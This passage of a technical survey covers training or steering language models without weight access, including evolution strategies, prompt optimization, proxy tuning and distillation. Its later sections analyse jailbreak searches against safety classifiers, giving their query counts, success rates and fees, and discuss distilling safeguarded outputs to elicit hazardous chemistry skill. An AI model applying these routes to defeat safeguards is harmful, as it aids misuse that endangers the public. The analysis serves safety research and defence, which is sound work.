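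That speed allowed populations of up to 1,048,576. Sarkar and colleagues used them to train a small language model from scratch with integer arithmetic only, which ordinary backpropagation handles badly. The model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a conventional model trained with gradients. This shows that evolution strategies can train a language model from scratch, but not that they train better than gradients, because the two models had different architectures. They also found that training from scratch required large populations, unlike fine-tuning models that were already capable.

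A bigger search space doesn't always help in fine-tuning, either. *ESSA* (2025) describes an evolution strategy that adjusts only a small set of numbers inside adapters, which are small additions to a model's weights. Its developers first train these adapters with gradients. In their Countdown test on Qwen2.5 7B, the method matched evolution strategies that adjust all the weights and did substantially better than EGGROLL.

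### Why 30 copies can be enough

Thirty random directions cover almost none of a space with billions of dimensions. Researchers at Cognizant AI Lab, including Qiu, have offered an explanation for how training can still work. It began with an experiment in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, in which Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles. Partway through training, all 30 altered copies did worse than the parent at nearly every step, yet the parent kept improving.

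To see how, split each random vector into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it:

ε_i = u_i ĝ + ε_i⊥

Here ĝ is the direction in which the reward rises fastest, and u_i is a standard normal random number. If the reward is linear, only u_i affects R_i, and standardizing gives Z_i = u_i. The update then contains the average of u_i², which is 1 in expectation, so the parent moves an expected distance α along ĝ.

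The perpendicular parts partly cancel when the update averages them. In each of the d − 1 other directions, they leave a typical displacement of α/√N, and together these add up to a distance of

α √((d − 1)/N)

With d = 7 billion and N = 30, this is about 15,000α, so the model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful one.

Whether that does harm depends on the curvature. Let Q be the matrix that records how sharply the reward bends downward in each direction. The irrelevant movement has a squared length of about α²d/N, spread evenly over all directions, and the average curvature is tr(Q)/d. Half the product of the two is the expected cost, and d cancels. Leaving out noise in the rewards and the effect of curvature on the copies' scores, one step changes the reward by about

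α|g| − α² tr(Q)/(2N)

where |g| is the length of the gradient. If the landscape is nearly flat in most directions, tr(Q) stays small even with billions of weights, and the model can absorb all the irrelevant movement. A larger population shrinks only the second term, so extra copies stop helping once that term is small. In the Sudoku experiments, the improvement per step leveled off at roughly 30 copies.

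The same formula explains how the parent can improve while every copy gets worse. With σ = 0.001, each copy lies about 84 units from the parent, while the averaged update moves the parent only about 8. The drop in score due to curvature grows with the square of the distance, so it is about 120 times as large for a copy as for the update. All 30 copies can therefore score below the parent, but the update uses only the differences between their scores.

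Smaller perturbations produced better copies but slower progress. Rewards change erratically with even slight changes to the weights, so the reward differences between copies close to the parent are mostly noise. Following only the best of the 30 directions also worked, but Dailey and colleagues got clearly better results from the weighted average.

Other experiments also suggest that few directions matter. In *Dominant-Layer ZO*, an evolution strategy that changed only the seventh layer of Qwen3 8B raised Countdown accuracy from 29.2% to 52.4%, nearly 80% of the gain from changing the whole model. Changing other layers alone worked much less well. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that smaller populations were enough for larger models. Cutting the population from 64 to 16 reduced the training reward by 0.035 for a model with 0.5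 billion weights, but by only 0.003 for one with 3 billion.

The population size needed (N) also depends on the reward. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han) reports that training on the usual loss can succeed with N = 1, while right-or-wrong rewards often need about 30. With right-or-wrong rewards, two altered models often get the same number of answers right, so comparing them doesn't show which alteration is better.

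### The dispute over forgetting

In January 2026, Abdi and colleagues reported that weight changes irrelevant to the training task still damaged a model's other abilities. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on Countdown with an evolution strategy and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Countdown accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but the HellaSwag score kept falling, to about 10% below its best. The HellaSwag score stayed stable when they trained with GRPO. After 500 steps, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had.

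Hoy and colleagues gave a more mixed account in April. They showed that most of the weights' movement is a random walk, whose squared length after T steps is about α²dT/N. For their 4-billion-weight model, this formula predicts distances of 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0. Training the model on four tasks in a row with the evolution strategy lowered its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, however, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. The model lost much of what it had learned on earlier tasks when trained for 300 steps per task, but kept most of it when trained for 100.

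In August, Ba and colleagues objected that the January test was too narrow to show general forgetting. It used one model, one training task with 200 examples, and one test of other abilities, so the model might have overfitted. They trained four models on larger sets of math problems and found that performance on other tasks mostly held up, although the weights moved 41 to 44 times as far as with GRPO. Undoing most of the individual weight changes and keeping only the largest ones had little effect on the trained task.

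Their case relies partly on a generous measure, which counts a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts is correct. Evolution strategies do well on this measure because they preserve more variety in a model's answers than reinforcement learning does. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) also found this in models with up to 32 billion weights. With one attempt per problem, GRPO had a higher average than the evolution strategy in all four models that Ba and colleagues trained. In the largest, Qwen2.5 7B, the evolution strategy lowered accuracy on the task it was training from 91.8% to 91.0%. Forgetting looks avoidable, but part of the reason may be that gentle settings also teach the model less.

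That month, some of the same researchers made a more basic objection in *HYPER-ES* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). They call direct evolution strategies "highly ineffective" for models with billions of weights, because nearly every random direction is almost perpendicular to the useful one. Their method first does about ten short training runs with gradients, each on a different part of the data, then uses CMA-ES to search for the best combination of the resulting weight changes. For the smallest model, this reduces the search to 960 numbers. That model averaged 57.1% on four arithmetic tests, compared with 56.2% for GRPO and 52.8% for a search without gradients. When the team replaced the gradient-trained directions with random ones, the average fell to 47.6%.

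These results show that gradients are a good source of directions, but the results are weak evidence against full-weight evolution strategies. The gradient-free baseline was CMA-ES on adapters, a different algorithm from the one Qiu and colleagues used. The argument about perpendicular directions isn't decisive either, because Dailey and colleagues show that the model can improve despite the same geometry, with 15,000 units of irrelevant movement for each useful one. The lead over GRPO was also small, averaging 0.6 points over three repeats.

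### Forward-only and API-only

Whichever side is right about forgetting, someone with only API access can't use any of these methods on the provider's model, even though the methods are forward-only, meaning that they train without backpropagation.

The score is a function f(x, θ) of the input x and the weights θ. An API customer chooses x, but the provider sets θ. Jailbreak searches can run through an API because they vary only x. MeZO needs the scores at two sets of perturbed weights, f(x, θ + εz) and f(x, θ − εz), and an evolution strategy needs the scores of 30 altered models at every step. An outsider can't get these scores, because every query runs at the provider's θ. Sending more queries or receiving every logit wouldn't help, because neither shows how the score changes when the weights change.

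An outsider who knew the right update still could not add it to the weights on the provider's servers. These methods therefore need write access twice in every step, first to test changes to the weights and then to apply the update.

A seed can generate a perturbation of every weight, so a customer could specify one by sending only a few bytes, and a provider could build an interface that accepts the seed. But that would let customers retrain the model, and a provider willing to allow this could more easily offer ordinary fine-tuning. Existing fine-tuning services train with gradients, so a customer with access to one has little reason to use an evolution strategy.

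Sarkar and colleagues describe evolution strategies as black-box optimization, and Cho and Han say they suit black-box rewards. In both cases, the method doesn't need to know how the score depends on the weights, or even whether it has a gradient. The term "black box" can cause confusion because the person running the method still has the weights and can change them. API customers can't change the weights, so prompts are their closest substitute for training.

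These methods most help people who have open weights but little GPU memory. Even training only small adapters with gradients took about 6 times as much memory as inference in Malladi and colleagues' tests on OPT-13B. The memory saving is just as useful to someone who wants to train away an open model's safety features. They could already try this with gradients, but forward-only training would let them try it on a larger model with the same hardware.

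Providers can benefit too, since they can train on the systems they already use to answer queries. The machines running an evolution strategy only have to share rewards, rather than gradients with billions of entries, because each machine can regenerate the others' perturbations from their seeds.

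## How close can prompts and helper models come to fine-tuning?

Someone with only API access can't edit the provider's weights, but they can optimize the model's input, combine its output with a smaller model's, or train their own model on its answers. In some experiments these substitutes match or beat fine-tuning, especially when there are few training examples. But most of the gains come from skills that one of the models already has, and several of the methods need more information from the API than commercial providers return.

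### Searching for a soft prompt

Of all inputs, a soft prompt is the most like a set of weights, because a search can change its numbers by small amounts. Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, optimized one without gradients. Their target was RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model with about 355 million weights that fills in blanks in a text. To classify a film review, they added "It was" and a blank after it, then compared the model's logits for "great" and "bad". The search works like this:

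1. Pick 50 random tokens and join their vectors, which have 1,024 numbers each. This gives a starting prompt p₀ of 51,200 numbers.
2. Fill a 51,200 × 500 matrix A with random numbers and keep it fixed.
3. Let CMA-ES propose 20 candidates, each a list z of 500 numbers between −5 and 5.
4. Turn each z into a full soft prompt, Az + p₀, and send it to the model with all the training examples.
5. Compute the losses from the returned logits, pass them to CMA-ES, and go back to step 3.

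The goal is to find the z that minimizes

L(f(Az + p₀; X), Y)

where X is the set of training texts, Y their correct labels and f the model. The budget of 8,000 calls allows 400 rounds. A two-class task has 32 training examples, so the model processes 256,000 examples in total.

Sun and colleagues had reason to expect that a random 500-dimensional slice would contain good prompts, because earlier researchers had reached 90% of RoBERTa's fully fine-tuned performance by adjusting only a few hundred numbers. A 100-dimensional slice often contained no good solution, while a 1,000-dimensional slice could lead to prompts that did worse on new examples.

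The table gives average scores on seven language tasks, with 16 training examples per class. In the last column, the soft prompts for three of the tasks started from a prompt already trained on MNLI, a large public dataset of sentence pairs.

| Method | Gradients | Average score | With the MNLI start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | No | 62.6 | – |
| Training examples placed in the prompt | No | 59.4 | – |
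| Soft prompt, ordinary training | Yes | 63.5 | 74.4 |
| Black-Box Tuning | No | 73.0 | 83.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | Yes | 78.9 | – |

Black-Box Tuning beat gradient training of the same kind of prompt by about ten points, even though gradients lowered the training loss faster. Sun and colleagues suspect that the gradient method overfitted the tiny training sets. If so, the advantage could disappear with more data.

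They also report beating full fine-tuning, but that result depends on the MNLI start, which the fully fine-tuned model didn't get. One of the seven tasks, SNLI, is nearly the same as MNLI, and its score rose from 46.6 to 83.8 with that start. Without the MNLI data, full fine-tuning was about six points ahead on average and ten points ahead on the task with the most classes.

The method doesn't work on today's commercial APIs, which accept text, not vectors. A vector found by the search usually lies between the vectors of real tokens, so no text can reproduce it. The method also requires logits, which the strongest models' APIs no longer return.

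### Rewriting the instructions

Optimizing a written prompt needs only a text API. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an evolutionary search in which a language model edits the instructions. This search resembles the jailbreak searches that use an attacker model, but its goal is better performance on ordinary tasks.

GEPA keeps a pool of prompts. Each round, it runs one of them on a few training examples and gives a language model the full output, the scores and any error messages. That model diagnoses the failures and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on the same examples, GEPA scores it on a validation set and adds it to the pool.

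A search that always edits the prompt with the best overall score tends to get stuck. GEPA instead tracks which prompts score highest on each validation example and picks one of those to edit, favoring those that lead on more examples. On four tasks, this selection method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the search always chose the best overall prompt.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes weights, on the open model Qwen3 8B. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task, where a rollout is one run of the system on one example, including the scoring.

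| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
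| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA's prompts improved performance more than twice as much as weight training did, with about a sixth of the rollouts. Like the jailbreak method PAIR, GEPA learns from the model's written output as well as from scores, which partly explains why it needs fewer rollouts.

However, this doesn't show that prompts have a higher ceiling. GRPO barely improved on HotpotQA and got slightly worse on IFBench, and other groups have trained with hundreds of thousands of rollouts. GRPO also beat prompt optimization on AIME, where clearer instructions probably help less than practice at long calculations.

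GEPA also works on closed models, raising GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2. Prompts that Agrawal and colleagues had optimized entirely on Qwen3 8B raised it to 62.0, about three-quarters of that gain. Someone could therefore do most of the search on their own hardware and send the provider only the finished prompt. Optimized prompts transfer much more dependably than adversarial suffixes, perhaps because most models respond similarly to clear instructions.

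When run to lower scores instead of raising them, GEPA found a harmless-looking instruction that cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME problems from 76% to 10%. The model mostly failed to fill in its final answer, so the drop came from misreading the required format rather than from a loss of mathematical ability.

### Training a model to write the prompts

An outsider can also use gradients on a model of their own. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to write prompts for the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose weights stayed fixed. The smaller model's input included earlier prompts with their scores and written criticisms, and GRPO adjusted its weights toward prompts that made the larger model succeed. On two tasks, including the criticisms roughly halved the number of training steps.

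| Task | Original prompt | GEPA | Trained prompt writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding mistakes in bracket puzzles | 63.3% | 79.2% | 91.3% |
| Working out who is lying | 52.5% | 67.5% | 90.1% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 57.1% | 63.9% | 65.4% |
| Customer service for a shop | 73.9% | 82.6% | 91.3% |
| Customer service for an airline | 65.3% | 79.2% | 83.3% |

These are large gains, but the reasoning tests had fewer than 50 examples each. On the pronoun task, the margin of error was about 16 points, so the lead over GEPA there means little. Sayana and colleagues also didn't fine-tune Gemini 2.5 Flash for comparison.

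On the bracket puzzles, the early prompts told the model to act as an expert. Later prompts told it to ignore the supplied reasoning, track the brackets step by step, and compare the results. The model could already carry out each step, but it didn't do so reliably without instructions.

These prompts were also fairly specific to the model. The ones that raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 63% to 91% on the bracket puzzles raised the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 72.5% to 80%, and the weaker Flash-Lite only from 42.5% to 47.5%.

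### What prompts can't make a fixed model do

There are mathematical reasons to expect that prompts bring out skills more easily than they teach new ones. The best-known argument, from Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, concerns attention, the step in which a language model decides how much each position in a text should draw on the others. Position i gives position j a share A_ij, and the shares add up to 1. The result is

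t_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

where v_j is a vector that carries information from position j. Now put a trained vector in front of the text. If it takes a share a of the attention, every other share shrinks by the same factor, and the result becomes

a v₀ + (1 − a) t_i

where v₀ comes from the added vector and doesn't depend on the text. Suppose position i was giving two words 60% and 40% of its attention. If the new vector takes half, the words get 30% and 20%, so the first still gets one and a half times as much as the second. The added vector can push the result in a fixed direction, but it can't make the model attend more to the second word than to the first. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the weights that set the shares.

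This limit applies to prefixes, which are trained vectors added at every layer. It also applies to soft prompts and written prompts, because a prefix in the same position can do anything they can.

Petrov and colleagues tested the idea on very small models. One had learned to sort numbers in ascending order. Fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while a prefix achieved 0%. Another model had learned four tasks, but its input didn't indicate which one to perform. A prefix could select any of the four with at least 90% accuracy. In a deeper model, a prefix achieved 93% accuracy on a new task that combined two of the old ones, sorting the numbers and then adding 1 to each.

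Prefixes failed when the task needed a skill the model lacked. On a task that required counting how often each number appeared, a prefix scored 0%, while a small adapter with the same number of trainable parameters scored 92%, so the prefix didn't fail for lack of parameters.

It is less clear how far this applies to large models. The equation covers one layer, and Petrov and colleagues point out that a prefix can indirectly change the attention in later layers. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes substantially change attention patterns in large language models even when they perform badly, and looks for another cause of the poor performance. A short prefix has little influence on a long input, while a long prefix can outweigh the input. The equation also may not hold for written text placed after the request, such as an adversarial suffix.

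Other theorems seem to suggest the opposite. According to the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025), a suitably built model with a single attention head can approximate any continuous function if it receives the right prefix. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) takes up the same question for models with random weights. But a suitable prefix can exist without anyone being able to find it, as the survey also notes. A commercial model's weights also weren't built for this purpose. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that, for a given one-layer model, there are datasets of only two examples that no soft prompt can make the model fit.

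Written prompts face a further limit because there are finitely many of any given length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 2^(15n) prompts of n tokens. A set of 1,000 yes-or-no questions has 2^1,000 possible sets of answers, so no model can produce all of them with prompts shorter than 67 tokens. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version, for prompts whose length may grow as any fixed power of the answers' length. It also proves that finding the best written prompt is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. This hardness result, like the lower bounds for zeroth-order optimization, concerns the hardest cases, and GEPA only has to find a better prompt, not the best one.

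Their results also suggest that the number of training examples has to grow roughly in line with a prompt's length for its success on them to carry over to new ones. A long prompt tuned on a handful of examples may not work on others.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a similar view from probability theory. They treat the prompt as evidence about which of its training tasks a model is facing. By Bayes' rule,

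P(task | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | task) × P(task)

If training gave a task zero probability, no prompt can raise it. Only a change to the weights can.

Despite these limits, a prompt can supply new knowledge, at least when the model already has the general skill for using it. Petrov and colleagues expected that example translations in a prompt would probably not teach a model a language it had never seen. In 2024, Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 described putting a grammar book for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, into the prompt. The model then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

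### Adding a small model's changes to a large one

A user can also leave the prompt alone and adjust the model's output. In proxy tuning, which Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, the user fine-tunes a small open model and measures how this changes its logits. They then add the same change to the large model's logits:

s(v) = s_large(v) + s_tuned(v) − s_untuned(v)

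for every token v in the vocabulary. The user converts the new logits to probabilities and picks the next token.

Suppose the large model gives token A a logit of 5 and token B a logit of 4, so A is more likely. Fine-tuning the small model lowers its logit for A from 3 to 1 and raises its logit for B from 3 to 4. Adding these changes to the large model's logits gives 3 for A and 5 for B, so B is now more likely.

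Liu and colleagues used the 7B versions of Llama 2 to steer the 70B base model, which had no chat training. On average, this closed 88% of the gap between the base model and Meta's 70B chat model, but results varied widely by task. On arithmetic word problems, steering raised accuracy from 9.6% to 32.0%, about halfway to the chat model's 51.8%. On open-ended questions designed to invite false answers, the steered model did better than the chat model.

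The large model doesn't always add much to the small one. On a Python test, a 7B model trained for code scored 68.9% alone and 70.7% when combined with the 70B model. Fine-tuning the 70B model directly gave 89.2%.

In standard proxy tuning, the small model never sees the large one's predictions during training. A later method includes them but has to query the large model about every training example. Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, reduced the number of queries with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts unknown values from similar known ones and estimates its own uncertainty. They queried the large model on roughly 1% of the examples, chosen to differ from one another. For a new example x, the Gaussian process predicts each logit as

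ŝ(x) = kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ s

where s lists the known logits, k measures how similar x is to each known example, K measures how similar those examples are to one another, and σ² allows for noise. The small model then trains on these predictions, and the method queries the large model only where the uncertainty is high.

With Llama 2 13B as the large model, average accuracy on 11 tasks rose from 55.92% to 86.85%, and training took 1.38% as many queries as the earlier method needed. Comparing only with the untuned model overstates the method's benefit, so the table also gives the small model's score when Xie and colleagues fully fine-tuned it and used it alone.

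| Large model | Untuned | Small model alone, fine-tuned | Combination | Large model, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 55.9% | 85.3% | 86.9% | 88.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 77.2% | 87.5% | 87.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 84.9% | 90.8% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 79.3% | 90.8% | 92.5% | 94.1% |

The large model accounted for only 1.5 points of the 31-point gain on Llama 2. Including it slightly lowered the score for Mistral and added 1 to 2 points in the other two cases. On one dataset, the method still did well when the Gaussian process had learned from only two queries, which also suggests that the large model contributed little. The tasks were mostly short classification and multiple-choice questions, on which a small fine-tuned model is already strong, so the large model might matter more on harder tasks.

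In its basic form, proxy tuning requires access to the logit of every token and models that share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes the vocabulary requirement by converting the predictions to bytes, and uses 1B models from the OLMo 2 family to improve Llama 3.1 8B. Proxy tuning can also work with partial scores. Liu and colleagues improved GPT-3.5's answers about recent events using only the top five log-probabilities.

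Xie and colleagues also tested a commercial API, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, which returned the top five tokens. They asked yes-or-no questions so that the important tokens would be among those five. Combining Qwen-Plus with a fine-tuned 14B helper raised accuracy from 90.9% to 93.5%, a gain of seven correct answers out of 275. The helper alone got only three fewer right than the combination.

Longer answers are harder because the user has to choose every token, so the API must support prefill, which Anthropic's newest models don't support. The method can't be used at all with models that return only text.

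### Training a new model on the answers

In distillation, a user collects a model's answers and trains another model, called the student, to reproduce them. With text alone, training minimizes

−Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})

where x is the question, y the collected answer and q the student's probability. If the API also returns the original model's probabilities p for each token, the student can learn from those as well, by minimizing −Σ_v p(v) log q(v) at each position. This provides more information per answer, but text is enough.

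Reasoning methods transfer well from one model to another. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. A 32B Qwen model trained this way scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, while the same base model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. The training data included R1's written reasoning, so a provider can make this kind of copying harder by hiding its model's reasoning.

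Factual knowledge transfers less well, because the student model can learn only the facts that appear in the answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that open models trained on ChatGPT's answers learned to imitate its style but improved little on tasks the answers didn't cover.

Some traits transfer through distillation only when the two models are closely related. *Subliminal Learning* (2025) describes student models that picked up a teacher's preferences from lists of numbers alone, but only when both came from the same base model. Distilling a closed model into an unrelated open one is therefore unlikely to copy traits that don't show in the text.

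The most important result for safety comes from *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, by Kaunismaa and colleagues (2026). They trained open models on harmless answers from a safeguarded frontier model, then tested them on hazardous chemistry. The trained models closed about 40% of the gap between the original open models and a frontier model without safeguards. The gain was larger when the safeguarded model was more capable and when there was more training data.

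Filters that judge answers one at a time are unlikely to block this material, because no individual answer is dangerous. A provider would have to notice the pattern across many requests, and some collectors spread their requests over many accounts.

### How the routes compare

| Route | New skills | Lasting change | Refusals | Cost of each later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | Mostly selects or combines existing skills | None; every query needs the prompt | Possible in principle, but APIs don't accept vectors | Longer input |
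| Written prompt | Same, plus knowledge that fits in the prompt | None; every query needs the prompt | Can overcome them as a jailbreak; filters still apply | Longer input |
| Proxy tuning | Whatever the small model has learned | None in the large model | Could weaken them if the API returns scores | The large model plus two small ones |
| Distillation | Part of what the answers demonstrate | Permanent, but only in the student | The student's owner can remove them | Running the student only |
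| Fine-tuning | Yes, with enough suitable data | Permanent | Can remove the model's own | No extra cost |

The limits of prompting offer less protection against harmful requests than they seem to, because answering such requests often takes knowledge and skills that the model already has, and prompts are good at bringing those out. Petrov and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the success of Zou and colleagues' suffixes. They argue that if a prompt can't easily create a new ability, safety training must have hidden the harmful one without removing it.

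Proxy tuning could also undermine safety training. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, applying the offset from a small safety-trained model cut the 70B model's share of toxic outputs from 67% to zero. An offset in the opposite direction could make a safety-trained model more compliant, but only where the API returns scores and lets the user choose each token.

Distillation does not change the provider's model, which continues to refuse. But no provider monitors the student model's inputs and outputs, and its owner can fine-tune it freely. If the student is capable enough for the task, this can be more useful to an attacker than a jailbreak that works only until the provider blocks it.

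Differences in running costs grow with use. A 1,000-token prompt adds a billion input tokens over a million queries, though a good optimizer can keep it short. GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than those of a rival method that also inserts worked examples. Proxy tuning is the most expensive to run because every answer still needs the large model's scores, and the 1.38% figure covers only training. If the API returns scores for only the next token, a 500-token answer takes 500 queries. A distilled student doesn't query the API, so its owner can keep using it after losing access.

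## How much do these searches cost, and how far do rate limits slow them?

API fees do little to stop an attacker from running these searches. The one-bit attack by Davies and colleagues took hundreds of thousands of queries against each of its two targets, but only a few hundred dollars in fees. Development work, spending caps and waiting time are larger obstacles, though mainly for the longest searches.

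### A cost model

The fees for a search are

fees = Q × (t_in × p_in + t_out × p_out) / 1,000,000

where Q is the number of queries, t_in and t_out are the average numbers of tokens sent and received per query, and p_in and p_out are the prices in dollars per million tokens. The full cost is

total = fees + H + D

where H is the cost of helper models and the attacker's own hardware, and D is the cost of the people who develop the method.

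The one-bit search against GPT-5's classifier cost about 0.026 cents per query. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-5 at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, 0.026 cents pays for about 210 input tokens or 26 output tokens alone. The queries must have been short and the answers nearly empty, as expected when a classifier blocks many of the queries.

H can include a lot of computation. In the attack on GPT-3.5 by Hayase and colleagues, the surrogate scored 8,192 inputs for every 32 sent to OpenAI. A search that scored 650 inputs through the API would therefore have needed about 166,000 evaluations on the attacker's own hardware, roughly two-thirds of the 256,000 in a full GCG run. The local evaluations incur no API fees and aren't subject to rate limits.

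Attackers can also do part of the optimization on surrogate models before they first query the target. When Zhang and colleagues started their comparison search from images prepared this way, the success rate against Claude Opus 4 rose from 26.3% to 64.9%.

### What published searches cost

The table compares searches by the feedback they used. A dagger (†) marks a figure we calculated from reported numbers or list prices.

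| Feedback | Target | Success | Queries | API fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients (GCG, white-box) | Llama 2 | 56% of requests | 256,000 evaluations† | None |
| Scores, with a surrogate | GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 86.0% of exact strings | Up to about 650 scored inputs† | Up to 20 cents per string |
| Scores | OpenAI's moderation classifier | 99.2% of new strings | 2,000, with up to 32 texts each | None† |
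| Scores | Llama 3 8B | 100% of requests | Mostly under 200 | None |
| Comparisons | GPT-4 Turbo | 100% of requests | 6.1 on average | 6 cents† |
| Comparisons | Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% of requests | 79.3 on average | 25 cents† |
| Attacker model | Gemini 2.5 Pro, undefended | 100% of scenarios | Median of 13 | Not reported |
| Attacker model | GPT-5 Mini, undefended | 75% of scenarios | Median of 58 | Not reported |
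| Repeated sampling | GPT-4o | 50% of requests | Up to 100 per request | $9 in total |
| Repeated sampling | GPT-4o | 89% of requests | Up to 10,000 per request | Not reported |
| One bit | GPT-4.1 nano, prompted to act as a filter | One harmful question allowed | 25,000 to 30,000 | $1† |
| One bit | Claude Sonnet 4.5's classifiers | Average score of 68% | 660,000 | $330 |
| One bit | GPT-5's input classifier | Average score of 75.6% | 800,000 | $210 |

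The estimated fees for comparisons assume 1,000 input tokens and 10 output tokens per query, and the estimate for GPT-4.1 nano assumes 300 input tokens. OpenAI doesn't charge for its moderation classifier.

The targets differ too much for the rows to rank the methods. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and the one-bit searches targeted classifiers that had already withstood long public attacks. The last two rows also measure success differently. Davies and colleagues scored answers to unseen questions about biological misuse, using a rubric that checked for specific technical details. They then averaged the scores of the non-empty answers. On Claude, the optimized input alone scored 25.5%, and simple follow-up prompting raised the score to 68%.

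Average query counts can also leave out failures. The comparison search on Claude Sonnet 4 had a limit of 200 queries and failed on 60% of requests. If each failure used the full 200, failures alone would bring the average over all requests to at least 120, so the reported 79.3 must cover only successes. The number of queries per success is then

q + B(1 − s)/s

where q is the average for successful searches, B is the query limit and s is the success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4 this gives 79.3 + 200 × 0.6/0.4, or about 379 queries. At the assumed query length, the fees rise from 25 cents to about $1.20 per success, which is still very little.

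### What the totals leave out

A universal jailbreak spreads its cost over every request that uses it. If it produces n harmful answers before the provider blocks it, each one costs

total/n + u

where u is the cost of using the jailbreak once. Counting only the $330 in search fees, this is 33 cents plus u if the jailbreak lasts for 1,000 answers, and $33 plus u if it lasts for 10. The cost of use is small but can involve many queries. Davies and colleagues raised the average score on GPT-5 from 75.6% to 94.3% by allowing up to 50 queries per question and counting the best answer.

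If a patch blocks one jailbreak, the attacker has to repeat the search but may not have to redevelop the method. Davies and colleagues argue that their attack exploits a general property of classifiers, so blocking one input wouldn't remove the weakness. Both companies have reproduced the attack and are working on defenses, so repeating it may now be harder.

Development can cost far more than the queries. The one-bit attack took months of work. If that meant one engineer for three months at $15,000 a month, D would be $45,000, or about 136 times the API fees for the Claude search. Davies and colleagues withheld their code and some of the details. They watched experienced research engineers try to implement the attack from the public paper, and concluded that it would still take substantial research. If someone released a working version, D would fall sharply for everyone else.

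Finding a jailbreak by hand also takes a lot of labor. In a public test of an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers, which offered rewards of up to $15,000, participants worked for about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chat interactions, and found one universal jailbreak. At $50 an hour, that time would cost $185,000. The automated search needed roughly twice as many queries, but it can run again without human testers.

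Better algorithms can also reduce Q without any change to the API. In the test on GPT-4.1 nano, one component of the method made the search about five times faster. Rate limits chosen to stop today's searches may therefore be too loose for later ones.

### Current prices and reasoning models

Prices vary widely between models. The next table uses list prices from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's *Pricing*, Google Cloud and Google. The last two columns estimate the fees for 660,000 queries, each with 200 input tokens and either no output or 500 output tokens, in that order.

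| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Fees, no output† | Fees, 500 output tokens† |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $1,320 | $17,820 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $1,056 | $14,256 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 | $20 | $528 | $7,128 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $264 | $3,564 |
| GPT-5 | $1.25 | $10 | $165 | $3,465 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | $3.75 | $99 | $1,337 |

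Output affects the cost more than input because reasoning models write many tokens before they answer, which Google, for example, bills at the output price. On GPT-6 Astra, 500 reasoning tokens per query would make the search more than 13 times as expensive. If a classifier blocks the request before the model starts to reason, there are no reasoning tokens to pay for, which may be why the GPT-5 search was so cheap.

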